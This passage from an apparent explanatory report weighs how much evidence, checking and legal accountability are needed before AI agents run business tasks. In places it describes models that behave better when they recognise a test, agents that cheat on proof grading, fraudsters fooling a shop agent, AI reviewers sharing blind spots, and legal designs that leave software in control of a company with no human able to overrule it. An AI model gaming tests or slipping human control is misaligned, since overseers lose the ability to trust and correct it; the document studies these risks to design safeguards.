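Less serious events are easier to measure because they are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a self-driving car has no higher rate. The hundred cars could cover that distance in two months. An agent's record can likewise show fairly soon that it rarely makes small mistakes, but the same record provides almost no evidence about catastrophic ones.

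A decade later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has nearly driven that distance. Its figures add up to about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The taxis had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about three crashes instead of 58, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

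But the 275-million-mile figure assumes that nobody dies. After one death, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Waymo's results also come from particular places. Analysts caution that its taxis drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Waymo built up most of this record by carrying passengers, which exposed the public to the risk while the evidence accumulated. Kalra and Paddock had expected some uncertainty to remain at release, and recommended pilot projects and rules that regulators revise as they learn more.

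### Using what is known before the test

The failure-free formula leaves out everything the company knew before it started counting. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference to include this knowledge. An assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its design target". The calculation then uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that statement.

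For example, suppose the shop starts out 90% confident that its agent fails at most once in 40,000 refunds, which is a hundred times better than it needs. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the chance that the agent is only slightly worse than the limit, since such an agent is hard to tell from a good one. The odds that the agent is good start at nine to one, and each clean refund raises them slightly. 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to one, so the odds only have to grow by a factor of 2.1. If the shop starts out 10% confident, the odds start at one to nine and have to grow by a factor of 171.

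| Confidence before testing that the system is 100 times better than required | Refunds without a failure | Miles without a death, from Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 300 | 69 million |
| 10% | about 2,075 | 476 million |
| Not used (failure-free formula) | 1,197 | 275 million |

A good reason for confidence can thus reduce the testing needed by three-quarters. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety system that stops the vehicle and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The equivalent for a shop could be a payment system that refuses any refund until the warehouse has scanned the returned goods. It is hard to think of an equivalent for company strategy, and Zhao and colleagues point out that engineers still cannot prove that a machine-learning system's design is correct.

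Confidence based on a mistaken assessment is dangerous. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of badly wrong safety assessments. Strigini (2025) shows how much a small doubt matters. Suppose an assessment puts the chance of an accident at one in 10 million per mission, but there is a 10% chance that the assessment is wrong and the true figure is one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000, almost entirely because the assessment might be wrong.

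### How staged release builds a record

A company deciding whether to keep using an agent next month doesn't need to know that the agent will be safe forever. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how far into the future a clean record justifies confidence. The simplest version of the calculation starts with the probability that the system has no dangerous fault.

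| Initial probability of no dangerous fault | Future cases covered, with 95% confidence of no failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | one-fifth of the past number |
| 82% | the same as the past number |
| 90% | three times the past number |
| 92% | five times the past number |

A shop that started at 90% and has since seen 1,000 clean refunds can therefore be 95% confident about the next 3,000. If those go well too, it can extend the period again. As long as the initial 90% was reasonable, the shop never has to assume more than the evidence supports.

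A track record justifies trust for a certain number of further cases, so a wider rollout uses them up faster. At 100 refunds a week, 3,000 cases last one shop 30 weeks. If the owner gives the agent to 20 such shops, they last a week and a half. Bishop and colleagues found that a clean year which would justify three more years with a constant number of vehicles justifies only one if the number in use grows steadily from zero.

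In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) also accept some uncertainty at release. They would allow a vehicle onto the road once its expected safety is acceptable, if the developer can be relied on to use feedback from the road to reduce the uncertainty quickly. For an AI agent, this means the firm must be able to detect failures and limit the agent's authority before the failures spread.

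### When an old record stops counting

A track record applies to a particular system doing a particular job. When a developer replaces the underlying model, the new one may be better on average and still fail where the old one did not. Littlewood and Strigini similarly point out that a bug fix can introduce a new fault worse than the original, and they see no way to rule this out except running the repaired program for a long time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems (2021)* likewise concludes that each new version of a self-driving car's software needs some road testing.

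Model changes are a serious obstacle to building a track record for an AI chief executive. Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Market, changed models within about three months of the shop's opening. At that pace, the three years needed for 59 major decisions would span about a dozen models, each with a record of about five decisions.

A developer's good history helps a little. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that a development method that has worked *n* times out of *n* has a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of working again, if nothing else is known about it. After five successful models, the sixth would have an 86% chance of success. This assumes that the sixth is similar to the others, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two software products are.

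A track record can also lose most of its value when conditions change but the system doesn't, even if the change is probably for the better. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has operated through a winter without a failure and is about to start its first summer. Bad conditions are less common in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car will be at least as safe as it was in winter, but 1,000 failure-free cases from the winter are worth only about 120 from the summer.

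The figure of 120 depends on the assumptions in the example, and the calculation doesn't yet cover software updates. But the principle applies to a shop that counted its agent's refunds in October and has to handle many returned presents in January. The October refunds are still some evidence, but much weaker than the same number from January would be.

How a company records failures also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that records that count failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. In such records, braking unnecessarily and not braking for a pedestrian each count as one failure. The shop should likewise count wrongly refused refunds separately from payments to fraudsters, because the losses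 differ.

### Failures that a clean record can hide

The formula assumes that cases are independent, but a strangely worded message that fools an agent in one shop will probably fool its copies in a thousand others. Even with a $200 cap on each refund, such a message could cost $200,000 in an hour, so a company with many copies also needs a cap on their combined losses.

Adding a second agent as a checker reduces this risk less than it would if the two agents' mistakes were independent. If each agent independently misses 1% of frauds, both miss one in 10,000. But if the checker misses half of the frauds that the first agent missed, both miss one in 200. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability much less than it would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs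 are difficult for everybody, and two copies of one model have even more in common than separate teams do.

A track record can also be too short to include rare, very large losses. Suppose that once in 10,000 refunds, the agent exposes the shop's customer records, at a cost of $1 million. That averages $100 per refund, twenty times what the shop saves. Yet the agent would have an 89% chance of processing 1,197 refunds without exposing the records. The cap on refunds would not help, because the loss does not pass through the payment system. The shop could prevent it only by denying the agent access to the records.

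People who want to cheat the agent also change the failure rate. Ordinary customers send roughly the same mix of requests each month, but a fraudster keeps trying until something works, then repeats it and may tell others. An agent that handled 1,197 honest requests correctly could still fail nearly every time it receives a message that works. The reporters who emptied Anthropic's vending machine behaved like this. A company can pay people to attack the agent before criminals do, but if they find no weakness, their attempts are still only a limited record.

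### Agents that recognise a test

A record from tests is useful only if the agent behaves the same way in real work. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published an experiment that shows how hard that is to establish. They trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

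After the training, however, the models wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and they misbehaved less when they did. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising tests, and the results don't show exactly how much.

Suppose an agent never breaks a rule when it recognises a test, and a company wants to show with 95% confidence that it breaks one in fewer than 1% of other cases. If the agent recognises no tests, 299 tests without a violation are enough. If it recognises nine tests in ten, a 1% violation rate would produce only one failure per 1,000 tests, so the company would need about 3,000 without a violation. If it recognises every test, testing can't show this, however many tests the company runs.

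An agent's beliefs about a test can also make it behave worse. Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, misunderstood how their test would be scored. Test results can therefore overstate or understate the risk in ordinary use.

An agent may act differently when it knows it is being checked. Companies can reduce this problem by basing the track record on real cases and choosing at random, after the agent has acted, which ones to examine. The agent then can't tell which cases will be examined. If companies instead approve every action beforehand, the agent may be able to tell that it is being checked.

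### What human executives have to show

No board requires a human candidate to make 59 major decisions without a failure. Researchers do not even agree on how much of a company's performance is due to its chief executive. They try to measure this "CEO effect" as the share of the variation in companies' results that is associated with who was in charge.

Markus Fitza argued in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 2014 that much of the effect earlier studies attributed to chief executives could be chance, because they serve for only a few years and good and bad luck don't average out in that time. If every company's annual profit were pure luck and every chief executive served for five years, some chief executives would still have better averages than others, and a simple analysis would attribute about one-fifth of the variation in profits to who was in charge.

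Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin disputed Fitza's method in the same journal in 2017. Using a different statistical model, they found that chief executives had an effect much larger than chance would produce. The two sides disagree about how to separate skill from a short run of luck, but both studied averages over large numbers of executives. Even if Quigley and Graffin are right that chief executives matter a great deal, a board can't tell from five years of profits how good its own chief executive is.

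Boards nevertheless have reasons to appoint people on limited evidence. A candidate has usually spent decades in jobs with increasing authority, and remains the same person after the appointment. Colleagues have seen how the candidate behaves under pressure. Directors have a lifetime's experience of how people fail, which helps them choose sensible controls. This is prior knowledge in the sense of Zhao and colleagues, and much of it has no equivalent yet for an AI agent.

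Requiring the agent to do at least as well as a person is fairer than requiring perfection, but showing that it does can take longer. Suppose that 10% of a human chief executive's major decisions fail and 8% of an agent's do. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a company would need about 1,240 of the agent's decisions, or 62 years' worth, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the agent's failure rate were 5%, about 124 decisions, or six years' worth, would be enough. Both figures are rough, because the formula works best with more failures than the second case would produce.

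### Widening authority in stages

For frequent decisions, a company can turn the failure-free formula around and let the agent's record determine its loss cap. If *n* is about 3*L*/*b*, then after *n* clean cases the company can allow a loss of about *nb*/3. With a benefit of $5 per refund, the shop's schedule would look like this:

| Failure-free refunds so far | Largest refund the agent may pay alone |
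|---|---|
| fewer than 119 | none; an employee approves each one |
| 119 | $200 |
| 299 | $500 |
| 598 | $1,000 |
| 1,197 | $2,000 |

The agent should propose an answer for refunds of every size from the beginning, with employees deciding those above its current cap. Otherwise the shop would let it decide $2,000 refunds based on its record with $50 ones, which attract less fraud. Even then, refunds for expensive items may be so rare that they need to be counted separately. A proposal should count as a success only if it matches the right answer and an employee has worked out that answer independently. An employee who just clicks "approve" hasn't checked whether the proposal is right.

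Once the agent pays refunds alone, the shop has to keep examining a random sample, or it will stop learning about failures. The count should include only the refunds the shop has examined and those that employees decide. The shop also needs a daily limit on total payments, in case one fault affects many refunds at once.

After a failure, the shop should lower the cap until it understands the cause. It can then raise the cap again using the stricter counts for records with one or two failures. After a change of model, the shop can replay old cases the same day, but it should return to a low cap until the new model has a record on live cases. The schedule therefore suits a shop with many refunds much better than one with few. An agent that handles 20 refunds a day regains its $200 cap within a week, but one that handles 20 a month takes six months, and the developer may have replaced the model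 again by then. A shop with so few refunds would do better to keep the cap low and rely on other checks.

A company could follow the same approach for the routine part of a chief executive's job. An agent might start by reordering stock within a budget, then negotiate small contracts, earning each power through its record on that kind of case. For the 20 major decisions a year, the agent could write down its recommendation before the human executive decides. This creates a record without handing over authority, but the record is incomplete because nobody sees how rejected advice would have turned out. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with cars, since a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. Only the recommendations that the company follows produce a clear result, so if it follows half of them, collecting 59 results would take about six years.

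## Checking the work instead of trusting the maker

If a company can check each piece of an AI system's work before using it, the system needs much less of a track record. Verification means checking a piece of work against a standard, regardless of who produced it. For example, a completed sudoku is right or wrong no matter who filled it in, and checking it takes a minute even if solving it took an hour.

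To replace trust, a check has to happen before the work takes effect and take less time than doing the work. Let *d* be the time a person needs to do a task, *c* the time they need to check an agent's version, and *f* the share of versions they reject and redo themselves. The person's average time per task is then *c* + *fd*, so delegation saves time only if *c*/*d* < 1 − *f*. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes for a typical code change and rejects 20% of the agent's changes. Her average falls to 27 minutes if each check takes 15 minutes, but if each check takes 50, it rises to 62, which is longer than writing the code herself.

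### Tests and comparison with an existing program

Suppose an agent writes a function that sorts the kitchen shop's products by price, cheapest first. A test might give it the prices $30, $10 and $20 and require the answer $10, $20, $30. A computer can run thousands of such tests in seconds, but each covers only one case. If the function deletes repeated prices, it will still pass this test. Then, when two kettles cost $25, one will disappear from the website.

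*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tests miss faults in AI-written code. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and its code passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of them. Language models then wrote new tests, which counted only if Claude's code failed them and the known correct solution passed. On 58.2% of the problems, Claude's code passed the hidden tests and the models found no new test that counted against it. About 134 of the 425 solutions that passed the hidden tests, or nearly a third, therefore behaved differently from the correct one. Some of these differences may not matter to users, because a bug report often leaves part of the desired behaviour open.

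When an older program already does the job, a company can run both programs on the same inputs and look for differences. Nobody has to work out the right answers, so a computer can generate as many inputs as the company wants. Ma and colleagues used at least 100,000 inputs per problem when they checked simplified versions of functions against the originals. If two programs agree on 100,000 random inputs, the failure-free formula gives 95% confidence that they disagree on fewer than about 0.003% of inputs of that kind.

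Real inputs may differ in kind from random ones. Random inputs would probably not have revealed the limit on long file names in the Rust version of Bun, which only unusually large projects reached. Comparing a new program with the old one also misses any fault they share, and it can't check a feature that the old program lacked.

### Review by people and by other models

A human reviewer can notice problems that no test covers. She may see that the sorting function duplicates one the shop already has, or that the shop wanted its best-selling products first, not its cheapest. But she has to read carefully, and reviewers are short of time and prone to automation bias. At the software company He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after AI use spread, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. *Level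 Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), an interview study of 24 developers with heavy review loads, warns that fatigue can lead to shallow or skipped reviews.

Review also depends on talking with the author, who can explain why the code does something odd. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most reviewers said AI-written pull requests had changed what they expected from these conversations. Some said the change was greatest when submitters took no responsibility for the code or merely repeated the tool's output.

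AI reviewers are cheap, available at any hour and able to read every change in full. They can also find real faults, as the auditors in *SWE-Proof* did, although those auditors had a correct solution to compare with, which an ordinary reviewer lacks. A company can still copy another part of the method by requiring an AI reviewer to support each objection with a test that the code fails. A computer can run the test, so a false alarm wastes little of anyone's time. But if the reviewer finds nothing, the company has no similar way to tell whether the code is sound or the reviewer missed something.

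### Machine-checked proof

Formal verification can cover every possible input. Somebody first writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI system then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a separate program, the proof checker, examines every step. The proof can come from an agent that nobody trusts, because the checker will reject it if any step is wrong. Lean, one language for such proofs, has several checkers written by different developers (Lean, 2026), so its users don't have to rely on a single one.

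For the sorting function, a natural specification is that the prices in the output must never decrease:

*y*₁ ≤ *y*₂ ≤ … ≤ *y*ₙ.

The function that deletes repeated prices meets this specification, and so does a function that always returns an empty list. An agent could validly prove either one correct. The specification also has to require that every price occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. For any list of prices, only one output meets both conditions.

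AI systems can now write many such proofs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine models formal specifications, mostly for single functions, and asked for both code and proof. Counting a task as solved if any model succeeded, the models solved 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%.

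Less than a year later, *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole programs. It adapted 43 real projects with a total of 2,705 specifications and gave agents 90 minutes for each project. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. The number of completed projects matters more, because a program with even one unproved specification may still have the fault that a proof would have ruled out. The graders also rejected the agent's work on about 14% of the remaining specifications as cheating, so a company needs safeguards against agents that change the rules of the proof instead of proving the code correct.

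Proofs used to take so much labor that only a tiny fraction of software had them. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof about a compiler that took about 96 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, while a comparable proof by hand had taken several months. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that agents with almost no human help produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three existing programs and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that AI is making proof practical for software in general. He has an interest in wider use of Lean, but the other results support the view that AI reduces the labor proofs require.

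A proof about a program covers only the properties someone chose to prove. AI agents, for example, built a Lean version of zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original, up to a size limit. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, so the project needed other proofs and tests to show that its program compressed data in the right format.

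*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which a Claude agent ran the verified program more than 105 million times with inputs designed to cause errors. The agent found no memory faults in the program's own code, but it found a serious one in the software that every Lean program needs in order to run. It also found that the part of the program that opens archives, about which nobody had proved anything, could be crashed by a 156-byte file whose listed size was several exabytes. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which reports on AI agents that wrote verified security software, likewise describes faults that the proof tool missed and that tests, trials with other software and human review of the specifications revealed.

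### Getting the specification right

With formal verification, people need to trust the specification instead of the code. This helps a lot when the specification is short, since a person can check a two-line specification of sorting much faster than a long program. But most requests to programmers are vague, and somebody has to turn them into a mathematical specification.

AI systems are much worse at writing a specification than at meeting a good one. When Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct formal specification for each problem, its success rate rose from 85% to about 95%. When it had to write its own, it did no better than without one. In a separate experiment, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Those that failed usually described some of the functions correctly but left others out. A problem in the shop's checkout might involve the discount, the tax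 and the receipt, and a specification that covered only the discount would allow any fault in the other two.

A specification for a single function can also be too weak or too narrow. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a function that should swap uppercase and lowercase letters and leave other characters unchanged. An AI-written specification required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so it would have allowed "a" to become "Q". It also excluded characters such as "+", which the function should handle. The proof tool accepted this specification and would also have accepted an empty one.

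The risk is greater when an agent reads faulty code before writing the specification, because the specification may then describe what the code does instead of what it should do. The proof tool would then certify the faulty code as correct. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three models on incorrect programs. They seldom wrote a specification that accepted the faulty code, but when they did, the code had misled them in more than half of the cases, and in 82% for GPT-5.5. A company should therefore have the specification written from the original request, before the code exists.

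People make mistakes in specifications too. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications behind them were too weak. Ye and colleagues had people review every specification, but several errors in the specifications and the reference code were found only when agents could submit formal proofs of errors.

One way to reduce this work is to write a specification that applies to many programs. For example, any translation should behave like the original, so one specification can cover many translations. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* used this idea to translate 1,276 statements from a textbook into Lean with about two days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand. These are the company's own figures. A new product would be much harder to specify this way.

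### When checks fail together

Every kind of check misses something, so companies use several. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of defects. If their errors are independent, 4% of defects (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. More generally, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses.

| Correlation between the reviewers' misses | Defects that both miss |
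|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.75 | 16% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% |

More layers of review also produce more false alarms. If two reviewers each independently reject 5% of good changes, together they reject almost 10%.

The main objection to AI reviewers is that their errors resemble those of the agents they check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) exam, using multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models, how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. It focused on wrong answers because good models often agree simply by being right. In a dataset of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

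Choosing a reviewer from another company helps only a little. In the larger dataset, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the rate of agreement, and sharing a basic design added about 8. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

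Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It underrated more accurate models because it could not recognise the right answer to a question it would have got wrong. A company that uses an older, cheaper model to check a newer one could therefore reject good work and still approve errors that both models make.

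Later studies found similar patterns in other kinds of work. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, though mixing models helped somewhat. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

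Business forecasts have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical range it gives of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasters have errors of equal size that are as likely to be too high as too low, and the correlation between any two is *r*, averaging their forecasts multiplies a single forecast's typical error by √((1 + 2*r*)/3). With *r* = 0.2, the error falls by 32%. With *r* = 0.77, the average for these models, it falls by only 8%.

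AI reviewers can still be useful despite these results. Even at a correlation of 0.75, a second reviewer reduces missed defects from 20% to 16%, which may be worth far more than it costs. But a company that stopped human review because it expected to miss only 4% would let through four times as many defects as it had planned for. Combining different kinds of check would work better. A test compares an answer with a number that somebody fixed in advance, and a proof checker follows fixed rules, so neither depends on a language model's judgement when it runs. That advantage shrinks if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests or the specification.

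### Controls on a purchasing agent

Companies can't prove that an employee who orders stock is careful and honest, so they have long limited what the employee can do alone and compared the employee's records with other people's. The same controls can apply to an AI agent that orders stock for the kitchen shop.

Suppose the agent orders 40 kettles at $20 each from a supplier that an employee has already approved. The order costs $800, below the agent's limit of $1,000. When the delivery arrives, a warehouse worker counts and records 38 kettles, but the supplier sends an invoice for 40. A payment program compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice, finds that they don't match, and holds the payment until somebody settles the $40 difference. None of these checks requires anyone to judge how the agent reasons or whether it is honest.

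| Control | How it applies to the agent | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | The payment system refuses any order above $1,000 and any orders that take the week's total above $20,000 | A misplaced decimal point, or a fault that repeats the same order |
| Separation of duties | The agent places orders, an employee approves new suppliers, the warehouse confirms deliveries and a separate program pays | Invented suppliers, and payments for goods that never came |
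| Reconciliation | A program compares orders with the bank statement each week, and staff regularly count the stock | Payments without an order, and missing goods |
| Logs | A system that the agent can't alter records every message and order | False reports by the agent about what it did |
| Sampled audits | An employee examines 30 of each month's 200 orders, chosen at random | Poor prices, and bad habits that no rule covers |

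The weekly limit has to cover all the agent's orders together, since an agent can split purchases as easily as refunds. Separation of duties works among people partly because a dishonest buyer would need a colleague's help to commit fraud. If one model fills every role, a single misleading email from a supplier might cause it to make mistakes in all of them. In Project Vend, the AI chief executive was a poor check on an agent that ran on the same model. So at least some of the duties should go to people or to ordinary programs with fixed rules.

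Sampled audits usually catch frequent problems quickly but can miss rare ones for months. If 10 of the 200 monthly orders are bad, a random sample of 30 has an 81% chance of including at least one of them. If only two are bad each month, the chance is 28% in one month and 86% over six months. The shop therefore still needs the spending limit, which restricts how much it can lose before an audit finds the problem. An external auditor can later test whether the shop used these controls.

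Most of this checking takes little staff time, because programs compare the records and employees step in only when something doesn't match. But the controls check whether an order was permitted, delivered and correctly paid for, not whether it was sensible. Mona's order of 3,000 rubber gloves for the café in Stockholm could have passed all of them except perhaps the sampled audit.

### Where checking gives out

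An auditor can call 3,000 gloves excessive because a café's use of gloves is easy to estimate. No similar standard exists for deciding to sell furniture as well as kettles, or for choosing between two good candidates. A person can check parts of these decisions, such as whether the sales figures are real, whether the sums add up and whether the company asked every candidate the same questions, but a proposal can pass all these checks and still be a mistake.

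The owner can't use the outcome to check a decision before it is made, and luck makes the outcome hard to interpret afterward. Suppose good product choices succeed 60% of the time and poor ones 40%, and the owner initially thinks an agent's choice is equally likely to be good or poor. If the product succeeds, the probability that the choice was good rises only from 50% to 60%.

Second opinions from other models are a weak substitute for checking the work itself. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms used language models to rank applicants for the same kind of job, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If all 20 firms had picked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by every firm. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% were rejected by every firm. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable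 by any standard, but models that make similar errors would also repeatedly reject the same good applicants.

A human executive could check an agent's strategy properly by studying the market, talking to customers and considering alternatives. Those tasks are most of the work of devising a strategy, so *c* is close to *d* and delegation saves almost no time. If she only reads the agent's summary, she saves time but learns mainly whether the argument sounds plausible, and language models are good at writing plausible arguments.

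The effort of review also limits delegation in software, where checking is easier. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) observes that AI may produce code faster but validating it often takes longer. Some companies have responded by giving up human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Opponents of this approach argue that people must remain accountable for what a company releases, and others would keep human review only for selected concerns.

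Selective review is the best use of limited time if the company can tell which changes are dangerous. Suppose the shop's agents produce 400 changes a week and a careful review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours, and the shop's programmers have 40 hours for it. They could spend six minutes on each change and miss a lot, or review 160 properly and leave the other 240 to tests and AI reviewers. The 160 should include every change that affects payments, customer records or the agents' own permissions, since a fault there could do far more harm than a misplaced picture. Somebody other than the agent has to decide which changes those are, because the agent could label a dangerous change harmless and nobody would review it properly.

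## Legal responsibility, audit and insurance

Some mistakes will get through however carefully a company checks its agents' work. Suppose a restaurant buys ten ovens from a kitchen shop, and the shop's agent mistakenly cancels the delivery the day before the restaurant opens. The restaurant's owner will want an explanation and compensation for the lost business. She may also want whoever was responsible to lose their job. The agent can write an explanation, but nobody can be sure it is the real one. The agent has no money to compensate her, and switching it off would not punish it.

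The threat of dismissal or a lawsuit also makes employees more careful before anything goes wrong. With an agent, that threat has to influence the people who choose, instruct and supervise it. Most people in EY's survey worried that organisations would not hold themselves accountable for harm from AI, so a company's promise to behave well is unlikely to satisfy them.

### Who can be a director

Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts a board in charge of each corporation and requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human rather than a company or other legal entity. California and Nevada have the same requirement, according to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*.

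British law is looser, requiring a company to have at least one director who is a natural person. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, any other legal person, including another company, can then serve beside them. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't be a director. A later amendment would require all directors to be natural persons, but it was not yet in force according to an undated note by the law firm Gateley.

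Some companies have announced AI directors and executives. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had appointed a program named VITAL to its board. VITAL analysed life-science companies and recommended investments. It was not a director under Hong Kong law, and the firm treated it as an observer. The human directors agreed not to invest without its support. This gave it influence, but they could have dropped the agreement at any time. In 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon Websoft named Tang Yu, an AI "virtual human", as rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. The title gave Tang Yu no legal powers or duties, and the company's human directors and officers kept theirs.

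Daeenabi argues in a law-journal note that American companies should be free to choose AI directors alongside human ones, because the rule that directors must be natural persons conflicts with freedom of contract. But a director's duties work partly because a court can make the director pay for breaking them, and an AI director would have nothing to lose. Its human colleagues might also feel less responsible. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, some managers felt less responsible when they read that an "AI employee" had written a document.

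The natural-person rule restricts who can be a director but doesn't limit how much work directors delegate. A Delaware board could let an AI agent set prices, order stock and draft the company's strategy, but the board would still have a duty to oversee the business. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a healthcare company whose shareholders sued its directors over illegal payments to doctors that cost the company about $250 million. In 1996, a Delaware court said in that case that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting problems to them.

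Directors can break this duty by failing to set up such a system, or by deliberately ignoring what it shows. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. By the same reasoning, a board that puts an agent in charge of a vital part of the business should at least receive regular reports of the agent's errors.

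The duty gives little protection to anyone outside the company. Shareholders have to show bad faith, so directors are not liable merely because a reasonable system failed or the agent chose a bad strategy. Any damages normally go to the company, and the restaurant owner would get nothing from such a case.

### A company with no people in it

Software might be able to run a company without being a director. In the United States, a limited liability company (LLC) has members instead of shareholders, and a private contract, the operating agreement, sets out how the company makes decisions. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed that an LLC with no members could serve as a legal form for software that does business on its own behalf.

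In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) describes how to put a program in control of an LLC. A founder creates the LLC and becomes its only member. She adopts an operating agreement that requires the LLC to follow the program's decisions, transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property the program needs, and then leaves the LLC. The LLC can still own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, but nobody inside it can overrule the program.

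The program would not have to be very intelligent. A company that doesn't respond to a lawsuit loses by default, so the program would need some way to hire a lawyer, but the founder could arrange for one before leaving.

Matthew Scherer, the main critic of this legal argument, thinks courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member left. He points out that New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", and that the statutes refer to members and managers who run it. Bayern replies that definitions do not override a law's operative rules, and New York's rules allow an LLC to survive for a time without members. Virginia's law even allows an LLC to begin with no members. But surviving a gap between owners is different from operating permanently without them, and New York sets a default time limit for finding a new member.

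Bayern has other designs in case a court sides with Scherer. A founder could create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and leave both. Or the LLC could have 1,000 members who barely know each other and an operating agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. Eleven refusals would then keep the program in control, and the founder could pay members in advance to refuse. Only one state would have to accept such a company, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state where it was formed.

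Bayern addresses what current statutes permit, not whether they should. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, objects to the consequences and expects criminals to be among the first to benefit, because a company with no people in it has nobody to arrest. Bayern leaves open whether courts could police fraud by such a company, since fraud requires human intent.

An ordinary customer could sue the company, but she would collect nothing if it had spent its money. There would also be no manager to question and no owner worried about a reputation. The state could dissolve the company, but that would not compensate her. The AI-run shops opened so far are different, since Andon Market's landlord and staff can sue Andon Labs.

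### Whether a firm is bound by what its agent says

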